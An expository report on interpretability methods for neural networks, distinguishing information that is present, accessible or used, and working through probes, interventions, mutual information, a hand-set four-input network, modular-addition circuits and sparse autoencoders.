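# What it means to say that a neural network encodes information, and how to test the claim

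## Three things "encodes" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, so engineers choose how the network learns but not what any unit represents. Interpretability researchers try to work that out by examining the network's internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread the representation of a concept over several units. Around 2015, researchers inspecting networks that process text found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the current line. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used a more systematic method, called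 probing, to find many kinds of information in network states, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

The usual verb for such findings is "encodes", and it is ambiguous. Someone who reports that part of a network encodes sentence length may mean only that its state varies with sentence length. Or they may mean that a simple procedure could recover the length from that state, or that the network's later computation depends on it. These claims need different evidence, and one can hold where another fails. (A stronger claim, that the network runs a particular algorithm over the information, also depends on the level at which one describes the network and needs tests of its own.)

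### Activations, probes and interventions

The networks discussed here arrange their units in layers. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged (ReLU(n) = max(0, n)). The number a unit outputs on a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector. A claim about encoding concerns a site in the network, specified by a layer, a position in the input (for a language model, usually one word or word fragment), and a set of units there or some combination of them.

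Combinations of units matter because a concept need not have a unit to itself. In a numerical example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a layer of two units has the vector (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs" and (0.6, 1.8) for "jump", and its vector for "dogs jump" is the sum, (2.6, 1.5). Both units vary with both words. But 0.3 times the first activation plus 2.0 times the second is 0 for "dogs" and 3.78 for both "jump" and "dogs jump", so this weighted combination varies with "jump" but not with "dogs". Such a combination is called a direction, and a set of directions treated as one quantity is a subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts in neural networks generally take this linear form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) connects it with the success of simple probes. The hypothesis is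 unproven, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of how to match networks to algorithms, argues against building it into the theory because doing so might rule out real structure.

A probe is a separate, usually small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at a site, labels each input with the property, fits the probe to some of the recordings, and scores it on the rest. Fitting a linear probe means finding a direction in activation space that predicts the property. This procedure doesn't change the network, so the score can only be evidence about what the activations contain.

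An intervention changes activations during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual on the altered values. One type, ablation, removes a component or a piece of information, for instance by setting a unit to zero. Another, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations. A third, the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces activations with those from a run on another input.

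In neuroscience, "encoding" has a second technical sense, in which an encoding model predicts neural activity from properties of the stimulus, the reverse of what a probe does. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same layer. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) ran both on speech models. In a model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could recover phonetic information from the top layers with fair accuracy, but that information made up only a small part of the layers' overall variation, so phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing their activations.

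### Measuring information

Whether a site's activations depend statistically on a property has a standard measure. The entropy of a quantity A, in bits, is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the values a that A can take and p(a) is the probability of each. It measures uncertainty: one fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent tosses have 2. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who has observed B. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

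I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

Mutual information is zero exactly when A and B are statistically independent, and it never exceeds H(A). Its value depends on how often the various inputs occur, so a figure in bits means little without a stated distribution of inputs. The formula also ignores how hard the information is to extract. Under a fixed key, an encrypted file completely determines its original contents, so its mutual information with those contents is as high as that of the plain text, even though nobody without the key can read them.

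### Present, accessible, used

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways researchers talk about "representation" into three levels: representation as information, as usable and as used. The corresponding terms in this report are present, accessible and used.

Information is present at a site if the activations there depend on it statistically, however hard it is to extract. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define "encodes" in nearly this way, as mutual information above some positive threshold, and point out that whether the property holds depends only on the representation and the quantity. This standard is easy to meet. Baker and colleagues observe that any non-constant function of some data carries information about the data, and by the same standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The early layers of a large network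 often preserve so much of the input that they contain the answer to nearly any question about it.

Accessible information is information that a stated class of readers can extract. The retina is the standard example. Its output contains the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the visual system has nothing else to work from, but no simple weighted sum of retinal signals gives that identity. Later visual areas carry it in a form that a linear decoder can read. A claim that information is accessible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of readers. Baker and colleagues' "usable" level also requires relevance to the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to read out of its brain but useless for the task. Here, "accessible" does not require relevance.

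Information is used if changing it at the site changes what the network computes later. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between information that someone could decode from a system and information that the system's own downstream computation uses. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people then categorised the object. Su and Zhang also define use by intervention, but they intervene on the quantity in the world and check whether the classifier's output changes. Their test treats use as a property of the whole classifier, so it would not show which layer the information passes through, and most claims about encoding name a layer.

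The three senses serve different research aims. Baker and colleagues say that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct", and that each level does not necessarily contain the one before. An engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new task needs to know what information can be read from its layers, whether or not the network used it for the old task. Someone studying how a learner develops may care about states that have no effect yet. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound and can do nothing with it until they learn what it means. Explaining why a system behaved as it did requires the causal sense. Evidence of use can also lack the details that the other senses supply. Biologists established decades ago that activity in part of a frog's brain drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still debate whether that activity represents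 "food" or "small moving thing".

The advice, then, is to state which sense one means, and there is some reason to think researchers don't always do this. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they use the word in print. Some marked a less strict level for their publications than for their thinking, and nobody marked a stricter one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that a researcher who writes "encodes" on the evidence of a probe may privately believe that the network uses the information. Readers can easily pick up that belief along with the result.

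### A network small enough to compute by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which the three senses are clearly distinct. It uses a task from comparative psychology in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, and some psychologists have doubted that neural networks could learn it in a way that generalises.

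Geiger and colleagues set the weights of their network by hand. Its inputs can be binary digits, x1 and x2 for the first pair, x3 and x4 for the second. Two hidden layers of four units each follow, called h and g here, and then a single output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
- g2 = ReLU(−h1 − h2 + h3 + h4)
- g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
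- g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

An output of 0 means "same relation" and anything above 0 means "different relation".

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero on any input, and their sum is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches. The sum of h3 and h4 is the same for the second pair. In the next layer, g1 + g2 is 1 when those two sums disagree and 0 when they agree, which is already the answer. g3 and g4 pass the two sums on separately, and their negative weights shrink the output for "different relation" from 1 to 0.01 without changing the answer. The table covers all sixteen inputs. In it, "match" means either 0,0 or 1,1.

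| First pair | Second pair | h1, h2, h3, h4 | g1, g2, g3, g4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| match | 1,0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| match | 0,1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| 1,0 | match | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| 0,1 | match | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
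| 1,0 | 1,0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |
| 1,0 | 0,1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |
| 0,1 | 1,0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |
| 0,1 | 0,1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |

A reader who looks up the network may find its last two weights given as +0.99, which must be a mistake. With plus signs, the four inputs on which both pairs differ would produce 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, and the network would output "different" when the right answer is "same". With minus signs, the sum is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0. *Causal Abstraction* also uses minus signs in its formula for the larger network that this one simplifies.

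Now consider what h1 and h2 carry about the first pair, supposing that all sixteen inputs are equally likely. The pair (x1, x2) has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Half the time the pair matches and both units are at 0, which leaves open whether the inputs were 0,0 or 1,1: 1 bit of uncertainty. A quarter of the time the activations are (1, 0), and the inputs can only have been 1,0. In the remaining quarter they are (0, 1), and the inputs were 0,1. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 bits, and

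I(x1, x2; h1, h2) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

One of those bits is whether the pair matches or differs. The remaining half bit is which input is larger. The inputs differ in only half of cases, and in those cases the activations fully determine which is larger. A linear probe for this property would score perfectly, because the direction h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2 on every input, which is positive when the first input is larger, negative when the second is, and zero when they are equal.

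The network does not use the order of the first pair. In every formula for the second hidden layer, h1 and h2 have the same weight, so only their sum affects later activations. Interventions show the same thing. On the input 1,0,0,0, the first two hidden units are at (1, 0) and the output is 0.01. Replacing their values with (0, 1), taken from a run in which the first pair was 0,1, leaves every later activation unchanged. Replacing them with (0, 0), from a run in which the first pair matched, lowers the output to 0. The later layers therefore depend on whether the pair matches, but not on its order. Trained networks can show the same pattern. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which three variables were decodable but the network used only one.

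A network can use a unit without using all the information that unit carries. In this network, h2 is active only when the second input is larger, and setting h2 to zero changes some answers. On the input 0,1,0,0, for instance, the ablation lowers h1 + h2 from 1 to 0 and flips the answer from "different" to "same". The answer changes because it depends on the sum. The network does not use the order of the pair, even though h2 carries it. A claim about encoding therefore has to name the information as well as the place.

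The same network shows how information can become more accessible even as its amount shrinks. At the input layer all 2 bits about the first pair are present, but no linear reader can extract whether the pair matches. Such a reader gives each input a score, a·x1 + b·x2 + c, and classifies by whether the score is positive. The scores for 0,0 and 1,1 add up to the same total as the scores for 1,0 and 0,1, so the matching pairs cannot both score above zero while the differing pairs both score below it. One layer later only 1.5 bits are left, but a linear reader can now get the answer from the direction h1 + h2. The network's final answer, whether the two pairs stand in the same relation, becomes linearly readable only in the second hidden layer, from g1 + g2. By then the order of the first pair is lost and 1 bit about that pair remains.

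Baker and colleagues make the general point that processing in the visual system can preserve or destroy information but never add any, so it is hard to see what the later stages are for if one counts only the information present. Those stages change its format. Which of these facts matters depends on the aim. A developer who wanted to reuse this network to put pairs in order would need only h1 − h2, since the layer after it has nothing useful for that task.

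At the last step, the output alone carries 0 bits about the first pair, because the second pair matches half the time whatever the first pair is, leaving "same" and "different" equally likely. Yet changing the first pair from matching to differing while holding the second fixed changes the answer every time. Measuring the correlation between the first pair and the answer would miss this dependence. Detecting it requires an intervention, or a comparison that also tracks the second pair.

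## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

The claim "The first hidden layer of the four-input network encodes the first pair" is too vague to refute, because its author could reinterpret it to fit any result. If swapping the activations for 1,0 with those for 0,1 leaves the output unchanged, the author can reply that the claim was about whether the pair matches. If a probe cannot tell 0,0 from 1,1, the author can reply that it was about the order. To make the claim refutable, the author has to specify seven things before running the test: the variable and its values, the population of inputs, the site, the unit of description, the class of readers, the behaviour affected, and the rival hypothesis.

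### Seven things to fix

"The first pair" could stand for a variable with four values (the possible combinations of the two digits), three values (match, first larger, second larger) or two (match, differ). The first hidden layer preserves the three-valued variable but loses the four-valued one, and the later layers use only the two-valued one. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the variable's values, and an author who hasn't listed them can pick whichever version fits the data.

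The population of inputs matters because two variables that differ in general may coincide on a particular sample. If x2 is 0 on every test input, the first pair differs exactly when its first member is larger, and no result on those inputs can show which of the two facts the network uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same problem in language models. A feature that separates honest from dishonest texts may separate formal from informal ones equally well if the honest texts in the sample happen to be formal. They conclude that a label such as "honesty" belongs to the feature together with the examples used to assign it. The amount of information also depends on the population. The output carries 0 bits about whether the first pair differs, but it would carry 1 bit if the second pair always matched. If a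 claim doesn't state its population, its author can dismiss any counterexample as untypical.

A claim that information is present "in the network", with no site named, cannot be refuted for anything the input determines, because the input layer contains it. A claim that names a layer but no unit of description can avoid refutation in a similar way. Neither h1 nor h2 alone shows whether the first pair differs, since each is 0 for one of the two differing pairs, but the direction h1 + h2 shows it perfectly. Someone who proposed a single neuron (another word for a unit) was therefore wrong, but someone who proposed "a feature" could say afterwards that they meant a direction. Joshi and colleagues find four uses of "feature" in the literature: a neuron, a direction, a component of a circuit (a group of connected parts that together carry out a subtask), and an element learned by a sparse autoencoder.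 A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each input.

If an author claims that information is accessible without specifying a class of decoders, they can answer each failed probe by proposing a more powerful one, until the probe itself does the computation they attribute to the network. If the claim is that the network uses the information, the only relevant decoder is the rest of the network.

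A claim about use must also state which behaviour it concerns, as the unit g3 in the second hidden layer shows. This unit is 1 exactly when the first pair differs. Setting it to zero doesn't change the network's answer on any of the sixteen inputs, but it raises the output from 0.01 to 1 on the four inputs where only the first pair differs. Whether the network uses g3 therefore depends on whether "behaviour" means the answer or the numerical output. It also depends on the intervention. On the four inputs where only the second pair differs, changing g3 from 0 to 1 lowers the output to 0, because 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 is negative, and this flips the answer to "same".

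Finally, a result supports a claim only to the extent that a rival hypothesis predicted a different result. Suppose the claim is that the network uses whether the first pair matches, and the rival is that it uses which member is larger. The earlier swap from 1,0 to 0,0 changes both facts, so the flipped answer fits both hypotheses. Only the other swap, from 1,0 to 0,1, can distinguish them. A researcher who hasn't considered a rival hypothesis could easily run only the first swap and count the result as confirmation.

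The opening sentence could be rewritten to specify these things: "Over the sixteen possible inputs, the direction h1 + h2 in the first hidden layer carries a two-valued variable, whether the first pair matches or differs. Changing that value there changes the network's answer, and changing only which member of the pair is larger does not." This claim is about how the network uses the information, so it needs no separate class of readers. A single input on which either change had the opposite result would refute it.

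### Marr's three levels

Claims also differ in how abstractly they describe the network. They are usually sorted by the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be analysed. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses. The implementation level concerns the physical form that carries out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeats Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level the register does arithmetic, which is why customers expect the same total whatever order the items come in. It could add in decimal or binary (the algorithmic level) and use gears or chips (the implementation level) without changing the total.

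The computational description of the network in the running example is that it computes whether two pairs stand in the same relation. This does not specify the algorithm. The network could check whether each pair matches and then compare the results. It could instead check whether x1 equals x3 and whether x2 equals x4, and compare those results. Or it could count the ones among the four inputs and answer "different" if the count is odd. All three algorithms give the same answers on all sixteen input combinations, so the network's behaviour cannot show which one it uses.

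The activations can rule out a variable. The inputs 0,0,0,0 and 0,0,1,1 both set the whole first hidden layer to zero, although x1 equals x3 only in the first. No later layer can recover whether x1 equals x3, because this layer has already lost it. The inputs 0,0,0,0 and 1,1,1,1 rule out the count in the same way.

Different units can also implement the same algorithm. A designer could replace h1 and h2 with u1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and u2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The direction u1 − 2·u2, like h1 + h2, is then 0 for matching pairs and 1 for differing ones. The network would still check each pair and compare the results, but its first hidden layer would carry no information about which member of a pair is larger. It would instead preserve whether a matching pair was 0,0 or 1,1, which the original network loses.

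| A claim about | Example | What it implies | What it leaves open | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the task | The network judges whether the two pairs stand in the same relation | Correct answers over the stated inputs; no intermediate variable | The algorithm and the units | Wrong answers |
| the algorithm | It computes whether each pair matches, then compares the results | The same answers, and a variable for each pair that later steps use; no particular neuron | Which neurons, directions or subspaces carry the variables | A stage that has lost a variable the later steps need |
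| the units and weights | The second hidden layer gives h1 and h2 equal weight | If complete, the output for every input; if partial, only that part's contribution | Which algorithm describes the whole most usefully, and what the task is for | Different weights, or an intervention effect that these weights rule out |

The table shows why some failed searches are only weak evidence against an algorithmic claim. Such a claim implies that its variables exist somewhere in the network, so no single failed search can refute it. If a researcher examines every neuron and finds none that tracks the variable, that refutes the claim that a neuron carries it, but the variable may still lie in a direction or a subspace. An algorithmic claim can be refuted only if its author specifies where the variables are and what kind of unit carries them.

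### Networks that add on a circle

Disagreement about levels mattered in research on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number n. With n = 12, as on a clock, 5 + 7 gives 0. The networks take a and b as input and score every possible answer from 0 to n − 1.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, review how interpretations of these networks multiplied. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that transformers (the kind of network behind language models) place each number on several circles, one for each of a handful of frequencies. On the circle with frequency f, the number a sits at the angle 2πfa/n. The network then adds the angles, which gives the vector

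[cos(2πf(a + b)/n), sin(2πf(a + b)/n)].

Researchers named this circuit the clock. Zhong and colleagues then found networks that average the two points instead of adding the angles, and called that circuit the pizza. By a standard trigonometric identity, the average equals

cos(πf(a − b)/n) · [cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n)].

Its direction still depends on the sum, but its length now depends on the difference between a and b, and is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The two circuits therefore contain different intermediate quantities, and Zhong and colleagues found both inside one network. This looked like strong evidence against the hypothesis that separately trained networks converge on the same solution.

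McCracken and colleagues propose that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks share a more abstract algorithm. They model each first-layer neuron as a wave of a single frequency, so that its value before the ReLU is one cosine in a plus another in b. With n = 66 and frequency 11, the wave has the same height at all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, so the neuron sorts the 66 numbers into six exact groups, called cosets. With n = 67 no exact grouping exists, but the neuron still responds to a set of numbers that lie close together once they are reordered by their position in the wave's cycle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset.

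A few groupings are enough to fix the answer, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem shows for exact groups. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 after division by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks each frequency casts a graded vote, and the score of a candidate answer k is

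Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n),

where the sum runs over the m frequencies that the network has learned. The correct answer gets 1 from each frequency and m in total, while a wrong answer would need every wave to peak near it. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on how many randomly chosen frequencies suffice. For n = 59, the bound gives five frequencies for a 90 per cent chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than 0.5. For n = 590 it gives seven.

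Trained networks fit this picture fairly well. The number of frequencies they learned grew roughly with the logarithm of n. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs were an exception, since they learned all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies.

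The claim that these neurons respond to approximate cosets adds nothing refutable to the claim that they compute waves. The definition of an approximate coset limits its size so loosely that any neuron that computes a wave will be active on one, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The support for the shared algorithm comes from the wave fits and the frequency counts, which could have come out differently. The shared algorithm also doesn't make the earlier findings wrong. Clocks and pizzas both narrow down the answer by combining groupings, but the claim that a network computes the angle sum is true only of clocks.

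### How well the levels fit

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels to explain the earlier disagreements, and place their shared algorithm at the computational level. That seems wrong by Marr's definitions, because the computational level describes the problem being solved, which here is modular addition, while the algorithm specifies intermediate quantities and a way of combining them. The mistake is understandable, because the clock, the pizza and the shared algorithm are all procedures, described in different amounts of detail, and only one of Marr's three levels is for procedures.

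Ku and colleagues summarise related, long-standing complaints from cognitive scientists. Allen Newell and John Anderson suggested dividing the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. James McClelland and other advocates of neural networks as models of the mind argued that many aspects of behaviour may have no functional explanation. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A trained network's weights are both the program and the circuits that run it, which can be separated in a conventional computer.

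For language models, the scheme can also give a false sense of understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that engineers know the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective. These seem to cover all three levels, but nobody can predict the models' abilities from them alone. Interpretability researchers want to find the steps that lie between the matrix multiplications and the task. Knowing the multiplications doesn't reveal those steps, just as knowing a processor's instruction set doesn't reveal what a program does.

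The computational level still produces refutable predictions. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. As predicted, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The test did not require access to the model's activations, and its result does not support any particular account of how the model counts.

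Marr's scheme fits the network in the running example well because the network's designers had an algorithm in mind when they set the weights. Training doesn't guarantee such a fit, and some networks may have no description much shorter than their weights. Marr's levels are most useful for sorting claims, so that one about a clock and one about a shared algorithm don't appear to conflict.

### The unit as a hypothesis

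The method often determines the choice of unit, since a researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder will find sparse features. Hu and colleagues argue that this order is wrong, and that researchers should treat the explanatory object, whether a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across a population, as a hypothesis.

Hu and colleagues' main evidence concerns selective neurons, which respond to one recognisable thing. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. In artificial networks, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task. The unit g3 is a small example, since it is perfectly selective for whether the first pair differs, but setting it to zero never changes the answer. Single neurons can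 still be the right unit to study in some cases. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues found interpretable units in image networks and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating them.

Learned features raise a further difficulty, because retraining the autoencoder that finds them can change them. Whether two runs found "the same" feature depends on a convention. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as shared only if the directions that detect them have a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the directions that write them back do too, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. This threshold is lenient in a plane. The directions h1 and h1 + h2 have a similarity of 0.707 and would pass, though only one of them tracks whether the pair differs. In a layer with thousands of units, the same threshold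 is demanding because two random directions are almost perpendicular.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders trained from 96 random starting points. Some features rarely reappeared from one run to another. But the main directions spanned by a group of these unstable features in one run accounted well for the variation in the corresponding group from another run. Two runs can therefore find different individual axes that span largely the same space. The runs were repeated trainings of the autoencoder, so the instability is in its description of the network and isn't evidence that the network itself changed.

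For example, we can describe the plane of h1 and h2 by those two axes or by the sum h1 + h2 and the difference h1 − h2, and either description recovers every activation exactly. Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence about a subspace therefore cannot justify names for individual directions within it, unless a further constraint singles out particular axes. Sparsity is a common constraint, but it can single out the wrong axes. At most one of h1 and h2 is active on any input, so they give the sparser description, and a sparse method would produce one feature for "first larger" and another for "second larger". The network uses only the sum, but this cannot be determined from this layer's activations alone.

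How much this matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a description that preserves the subspace may be enough for steering, but that editing a single fact requires the individual elements.

Hu and colleagues recommend comparing a proposed unit with the next larger and smaller ones. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the population still carries out the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would account for the behaviour. The choice of unit also depends on stating precisely what behaviour needs explaining.

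This is the first of five principles, all of which rest on a preliminary one, that every inference depends on how one measures. Even the results of activation patching vary with how a researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. The second of the five is the familiar distinction between decodable and used information. The third is the distinction between having an effect and having a particular role. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions downstream, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution.

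The fourth principle is to examine how the roles depend on one another. Mice that are about to move show preparatory activity in both halves of a motor region. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. The recovery therefore depended on the other half, which experimenters would have missed by studying either half alone. The fifth principle is to look for what stays constant across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then to reconsider the original choice of unit. The modular-addition researchers did this, though they did not frame their work that way. Hu and colleagues support their principles with cases like these, but do not compare studies that followed the principles with studies that did not.

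### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi and colleagues approach the same problem through the theory of causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or whether two things vary together. The second is intervention, or what happens to one if somebody changes the other. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not in general settle a question on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that this is true for almost all structural causal models, which are systems of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes.

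Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. The probe's success does not show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer might carry some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. This result does not justify calling the layer "the" refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might have the same effect. A counterfactual claim is about one event, for example that a certain change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

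Reaching the right rung is thus necessary but may not be enough. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. The rival hypothesis belongs in that last set. A patching experiment can identify a circuit that is sufficient to change the behaviour without ruling out several others.

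They also treat the counterfactual rung as mostly out of reach, because it requires a structural model as well as the ability to intervene. This seems too strict for claims about activations. Pearl's procedure is to infer the unobserved background factors from what happened, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. In a deterministic network the only background factors are the input and the weights, and a researcher with full access has both. Rerunning the four-input network on 1,0,0,0 with h1 set to 0 therefore shows what it would have output in that particular case. The difficulty returns when the claim concerns a concept such as honesty, because someone must first decide which change to the activations counts as removing it.

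Some researchers doubt that this much precision is worth the effort. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is a reason to expect success on another only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second, and they cite probes that stopped working when the data changed. Their reply is persuasive when people will rely on a method in new conditions, but less so for exploratory work. Joshi and colleagues state in their checklist for authors that they do not mean to discourage such work.

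Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports, using language models to annotate 186 claims from 50 papers. By the main count, 53.5 per cent of the claims used language from a higher rung than their method could support. Treating conventional phrases more leniently reduced this to 47 per cent. The figure is only a rough indication, because the rates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent when eight models classified the same claims separately. It also depends on how "encodes" is classified. The annotators' instructions put the word on the counterfactual rung, so every probing study that used it was counted as overstating its result by two rungs. But the checklist in the same paper puts "X encodes Y" on the rung of association, where a probe is sufficient evidence.

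## Testing whether the information is there and what could read it

A probe can test whether information is present at a site, or whether a stated class of readers can access it, but not whether the network uses it. Even for presence and access, a high score may reflect the input or what the probe itself learned, and a low score may only mean that the probe was poor.

### Running a probing study

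Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a linear reader can recover each word's part of speech from one layer of a language model. They need text in which people have tagged every word, preferably including words whose tag depends on the sentence ("love" is a noun in "love is blind" but can also be a verb). They run the model on the text and store the layer's vector for each word together with the word's tag.

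Researchers then split these examples into three sets, for training the probe, choosing its settings and computing the final score. A random split usually puts the same words in all three, so a probe can score well by memorising individual words, for example that "table" is a noun. Keeping all occurrences of a word in one set prevents this.

The simplest common probe, a linear probe, multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each tag and converts the results into probabilities. The main alternative is a small network with hidden layers, which can find more complicated patterns but can also fit chance patterns in the data. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, describe software that automates the procedure, and they recommend training probes over a wide range of complexity. For a linear probe, they control complexity by penalising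 the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which roughly tracks how many independent directions the probe reads. Training two kinds of probe at fifty settings each on twelve layers already requires 1,200 probes.

The score means little without baselines. If nine words in ten had the same tag, a probe that ignored the activations could score 90 per cent. Researchers therefore compare the probe's score with the score from always guessing the most common tag, and with the score of a probe on the model's input vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Two more baselines, random labels and random networks, come later in this section.

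Ferreira and colleagues advise comparing trends between layers or models instead of interpreting a single score, and trusting a difference more if it holds for probes of varying complexity. They also warn against comparing vectors of different lengths, since a shorter vector may reach its best score with a simpler probe and so look better than it is.

### Why presence says little about a network

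It is natural to read a probe's score as a measure of how much the network has worked out about its input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that if "how much" means mutual information, this reading fails. Let S be the input sentence, R the activations of a layer and T the property. The layer computes R from S alone, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can increase what it carries about T:

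I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then someone with unlimited computing power could recover S from R, and the same theorem applied in that direction gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The two quantities must therefore be equal, so the layer carries exactly as much information about syntax, or about anything else, as the sentence itself.

Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and the space of vectors is continuous, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same vector. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.) In the four-input network, however, the first hidden layer does give two inputs, 0,0 and 1,1, the same vector.

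Large networks seem to preserve a great deal of information in practice too. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the activations of VGG19, an image-recognition network, and then searched for an image whose activations matched the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers, they recovered the original image closely even when the correlation between the noisy and original activations had dropped to about 0.3. Their reader was a lengthy search that ran the network itself, so the result shows that the details were present but not whether a simple reader could extract them.

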